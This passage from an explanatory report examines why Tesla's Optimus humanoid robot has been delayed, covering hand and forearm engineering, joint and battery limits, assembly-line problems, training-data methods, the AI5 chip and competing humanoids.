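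Musk again did not say how many robots Tesla would build, as Hale (2026) noted two days later in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*. Tesla's latest quarterly update still had a dash instead of a capacity figure for Optimus. Without a number, "large-scale" could mean anything from a few thousand robots a week to the full 20,000.

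## The engineering problems behind the delays

Musk told shareholders on December 3, 2026, that three things determine how useful Optimus can be: its AI software, its AI chip and its electromechanical dexterity, as 박 reported in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (2026). Dexterity here means how well the motors, gears and fingers turn commands into movement. Tesla's best-documented problems are with dexterity, especially in the hand.

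### The hand and forearm

On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Musk said that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined. Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of space. Every independent movement needs an actuator, and a motor small enough to fit inside a finger is too weak to hold anything heavy. Tesla therefore put all of the hand's actuators in the forearm, which is also where many of the muscles that move human fingers sit, pulling on long tendons.

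Liao and Wang reported that Tesla uses tendons together with ball screws. A ball screw is a threaded rod with a nut that rolls along it on small steel balls. In a typical design, the motor turns the rod, which moves the nut, and the nut pulls the tendon, a cable that bends the finger. This converts the fast, weak rotation of a small motor into a slow, strong pull.

In this arrangement, the cables stretch and rub, so the software can't calculate a fingertip's exact position from the motor's position alone. The heavier forearm also puts more load on the rest of the arm. One extra kilogram half a meter from the shoulder adds about 5 newton-meters to the load on the shoulder motor whenever the robot holds its arm straight out.

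Liao and Wang count 22 degrees of freedom in each hand, with four joints in each of the five fingers and two in the wrist. The Decoder counts 22 in the hand and three more in the forearm. Tesla therefore has to fit 44 to 50 independent movements into the two arms below the elbow. But as 박 points out, more joints don't guarantee precise work. The robot must also adjust its grip to an object's size, weight and material. It needs touch sensors to do this because a camera can't measure how hard a finger is pressing.

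In November 2024, Tesla expected to finish integrating the touch sensors, fine control through tendons and a lighter forearm by the end of the year. In summer 2025, the hands still couldn't carry much. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed* relayed a report that Tesla was evaluating samples from several hand suppliers and testing at least three technical approaches. Tesla had developed its own hand at great expense, so these tests suggest that it no longer assumed it would use its own design.

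By October 2025 Tesla had a stock of robot bodies without hands or forearms, and no clear date for completing them. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025), which drew on The Information's reporting, attributed this to the design of the hand. Tesla had secured parts for more than 1,000 robots, so it could presumably keep building bodies while engineers changed the hands. Insiders said the company had identified the hand and arm problems that summer, but Kovac had publicly described the added weight and the conflict between padding and touch in November 2024.

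The V3 hand is also slow to assemble. Workers manually fit more than 100 screws and other small parts, according to Lambert's summary of a September 2026 report by The Information. If that is the count for one hand, workers would have to fit at least 4 million of these parts a week to reach Musk's eventual rate of 20,000 robots. They could build a few hundred robots a week manually, but the full rate almost certainly requires a hand that machines can assemble.

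Wear is another problem. Musk said in October 2026 that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but still survive constant use, and that a robot can't heal as human skin does. Replacing whole hands would be expensive. TrendForce expects hands to make up 20% to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run.

*Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that staff can swap quickly, instead of relying on touch sensors inside the hand. The glove would take most of the scratches and cuts, and replacing it wouldn't require discarding the motors and tendons. However, it wouldn't protect the cables and gears underneath, and the software may need to recalibrate the sensors after each change.

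The hand was still unfinished in late 2026. When an analyst asked in October which parts of the design were still changing, a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware, and Musk agreed that it was the main issue.

### Joints, gears and battery

In mid-2025, Liao and Wang also reported that the joint motors overheated, the transmissions wore out early, and the battery didn't last long enough. A transmission is the gears or screws that carry a motor's force to the joint.

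These faults are related, so fixing one can worsen another. A motor's turning force rises roughly in proportion to its electric current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force produces about four times the heat. A humanoid's knee motors hold up its weight when its legs are bent, so they can heat up even when the robot is standing still. A larger motor would run cooler, but it would add weight for the other joints to carry, as would a larger battery.

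With 50-to-1 gearing, the motor needs to supply only about a fiftieth of the force at the joint, plus enough to overcome friction. But the gear teeth must withstand the shock of every step and fall. Liao and Wang's supply-chain sources considered this a problem for the whole industry. They said that it was difficult to combine strength, low weight and cooling in current motors, and that most humanoids used non-standard parts, which raised costs.

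TrendForce suggested that software could extend the robot's running time by planning movements that use less energy. It considered the efficiency of the joint motors and transmissions the more basic limit, since this determines how much of the battery's energy becomes movement rather than heat.

Tesla seems not to have published what it changed in the joints during the 2025 redesign, or how long a V3 runs on one charge. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported from the October 2026 call that most of the robot's electromechanical design had begun to settle, with the hand as the most difficult exception. But Tesla's engineer said custom gears remained a reliability concern, and Musk said the robot must not wear out after a month of use.

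Musk described a one-month lifespan as something to avoid, and he didn't say that current robots wear out that quickly. Durability matters commercially because, at the $20,000 price he suggested in 2024, a customer who had to replace a robot every month would spend $240,000 a year, far more than most factory workers earn.

### The production line

According to Lambert's summary, parts arrive out of alignment on the Fremont assembly line, and suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes. The Information also mentioned trouble with the automated equipment.

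Misaligned parts are a bigger problem for machines than for people. A worker who finds a hole slightly out of place can tilt the part or reach for another one, while a simple automated station repeats the same movement and jams. Tesla also makes nearly all the production equipment itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This gives Tesla control over the line, but it means the company is debugging new machines and a new robot at the same time.

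Supplier quality matters because each robot has so many parts. If each of a robot's 10,000 parts had a one-in-10,000 chance of being defective, independently of the others, only about 37% of robots would have no defective parts. If suppliers cut the defect rate to one in 100,000, that share would rise to about 90%. Many defects wouldn't stop a robot from working, but with this many parts, a supplier can do well by ordinary standards and still cause frequent stoppages.

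These problems are common in new factories, and time and money usually reduce them. They are a weaker reason to doubt the robot than the hand is, because Tesla knows how to improve a production line but hasn't yet shown that it can make a hand that is both sensitive and durable.

### Teaching the robot to work

Even with better hardware, Tesla's robot still couldn't generalize, and teleoperation has made that weakness harder to see. When Tesla demonstrated its new hand design in November 2024, a person was controlling the hand. Electrek didn't object, and had little reason to, since Tesla was demonstrating hardware. But the demonstration showed only what the fingers could do, not whether the software could have chosen the same movements.

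A Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 again raised the question of whether people were operating Optimus remotely. In a Reddit video described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), an Optimus handing out water bottles moved both hands up towards its head and fell backward. The gesture resembled someone taking off a virtual-reality headset, which would be strange for a robot acting on its own. Teleoperation is therefore a plausible explanation, though faulty software can also produce odd movements.

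Under Kumar, Tesla moved towards reinforcement learning and learning from video. Reinforcement learning suits walking and dancing because a simulation can easily check whether the robot stayed upright. Handling objects is harder because the simulation must reproduce how a cable bends or a box slips, and engineers must find a way to score success at each task. Video can show the robot what to do, but it doesn't record how hard the person pressed, so the software has to work that out. It also has to adapt the movements to a robot's hand, which differs from a human one.

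According to Huxiu, Elluswamy said in July 2026 that Optimus's training data comes from three sources: robots watching factory employees at work, high-quality demonstrations recorded by a dedicated team, and internet videos of people handling things. PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) reported Tesla's claim that Optimus will be the first humanoid to learn work without programming.

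The paid demonstrations are expensive. Tesla offered its data collectors up to $48 an hour in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Some factory workers also had to wear motion-capture suits to teach Optimus their movements. *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus* (Rochefort, 2026) reported that workers balked, knowing that Tesla intended the robot to replace them eventually. Elluswamy's reported list suggests more reliance on cameras, since a robot can watch a worker who wears no special equipment. That would make collection cheaper but wouldn't remove the workers' objection.

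Tesla doesn't face this difficulty with its cars, because each customer trip can pair camera footage with the driver's actions. Tesla's driver-assistance system had 1.7 million paying users by December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. If each drove an hour a day, they would produce 1.7 million hours of driving daily. Tangermann puts all of Optimus's training data at hundreds of thousands of hours. Tesla surely doesn't save every hour its customers drive, but it can choose the most useful moments.

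Even with that much training, Optimus reportedly needs days to learn a basic task. That is too slow for a general-purpose robot, which is supposed to handle a new job or a rearranged workplace without retraining, though it might be acceptable for a machine that will repeat one job for years.

### The Optimus Academy and the AI5 chip

Tesla plans to make up for its lack of a robot fleet with the Optimus Academy. Training would start with data from humans. The robots would then repeat tasks in simulation and in the real world, and Tesla would use their successes and failures to improve the software.

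If the first 10,000 robots practiced for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily and match Optimus's existing data in roughly two to nine days. The recordings would also include the robot's joint positions and the result of each attempt, which ordinary video lacks. But the Academy depends on the hardware. Fragile hands would break during practice, and whenever Tesla changed the hand, some of what the software had learned with the old one would no longer apply. People would also have to reset many tasks and repair the robots.

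More data may not be enough if the AI architecture, the basic structure of the software that learns, makes poor use of it. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla was still working through problems with the architecture, Lambert reported.

Tesla also plans to put its AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027 and expects the chip to have about ten times the computing power of the current AI4. A robot has to react within a fraction of a second when something slips, so much of its software must run on board, where the chip's computing power and memory limit how large the software can be. Tesla has reduced the memory of AI5 and its successor, AI6, to make more robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026). Musk said the effect on performance would be negligible. He may be right if the planned software doesn't need the extra memory, but outsiders can't test this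 until the chip is in use.

### What the robots do in Tesla's factories

In mid-2025, Electrek relayed the most specific claim about Optimus's work, an AI Invest report that the robots were only moving batteries in Tesla's battery workshops, at less than half the efficiency of human workers. The report didn't explain how efficiency was measured, so the figure is uncertain. The report is consistent with Musk's admission in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work.

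A robot that works at half a human's speed could still be useful because it can work longer hours. At 45% of a worker's pace, it would complete an eight-hour shift's work in about 18 hours. This is only worthwhile if the battery, joints and hands can last that long and nobody has to stand beside the robot.

Lambert reported that in September 2026 the Optimus robots in Tesla's factories were still working in tightly controlled, supervised areas, and that Tesla had programmed them for specific tasks. Those limits are sensible for a prototype, but they contradict the idea that Optimus already learns its work just by watching.

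### Rival robots and the promised video

Musk maintains that no competitor is close to Tesla. In October 2026, he argued that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the dances Optimus performed in May 2025.

Lambert disagreed with Musk's ranking. He wrote that the Chinese car maker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along, and that every humanoid company was struggling with hands, durability and AI. Figure, which had hired Bernholtz from Tesla, is working on touch sensing and object handling. The hand made by the Singaporean company Sharpa also has 22 degrees of freedom, and each fingertip has a tiny camera and more than 1,000 touch-sensing points. Sharpa's robot played cards with visitors at a trade show in January 2026.

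This evidence suggests that Tesla's difficulties are mostly shared across the industry and that its hand isn't unique. It doesn't establish who is ahead, because the companies choose their own demonstrations and a card game doesn't show how long a hand would last in a factory.

The video of unprogrammed tasks that Musk promised in October doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, though his two months had not yet run out. Tesla and SpaceX did show "Groktimus", which combines Tesla's vision technology with the AI model Grok. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reported that it played the video game *Diablo IV* from the screen image alone. Musk's companies presented this as a step towards general control of Optimus, but the demonstration involved no robot, so the software never had to judge an object's weight or keep its grip on one.

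On December 5 Tesla's British subsidiary posted a video advertising an exhibition in London. It shows an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, adding a card to a house of cards and picking up a raspberry without crushing it, all skills the hand has lacked. 박 presumed that it was a concept video and not a recording of what the hand can do today.
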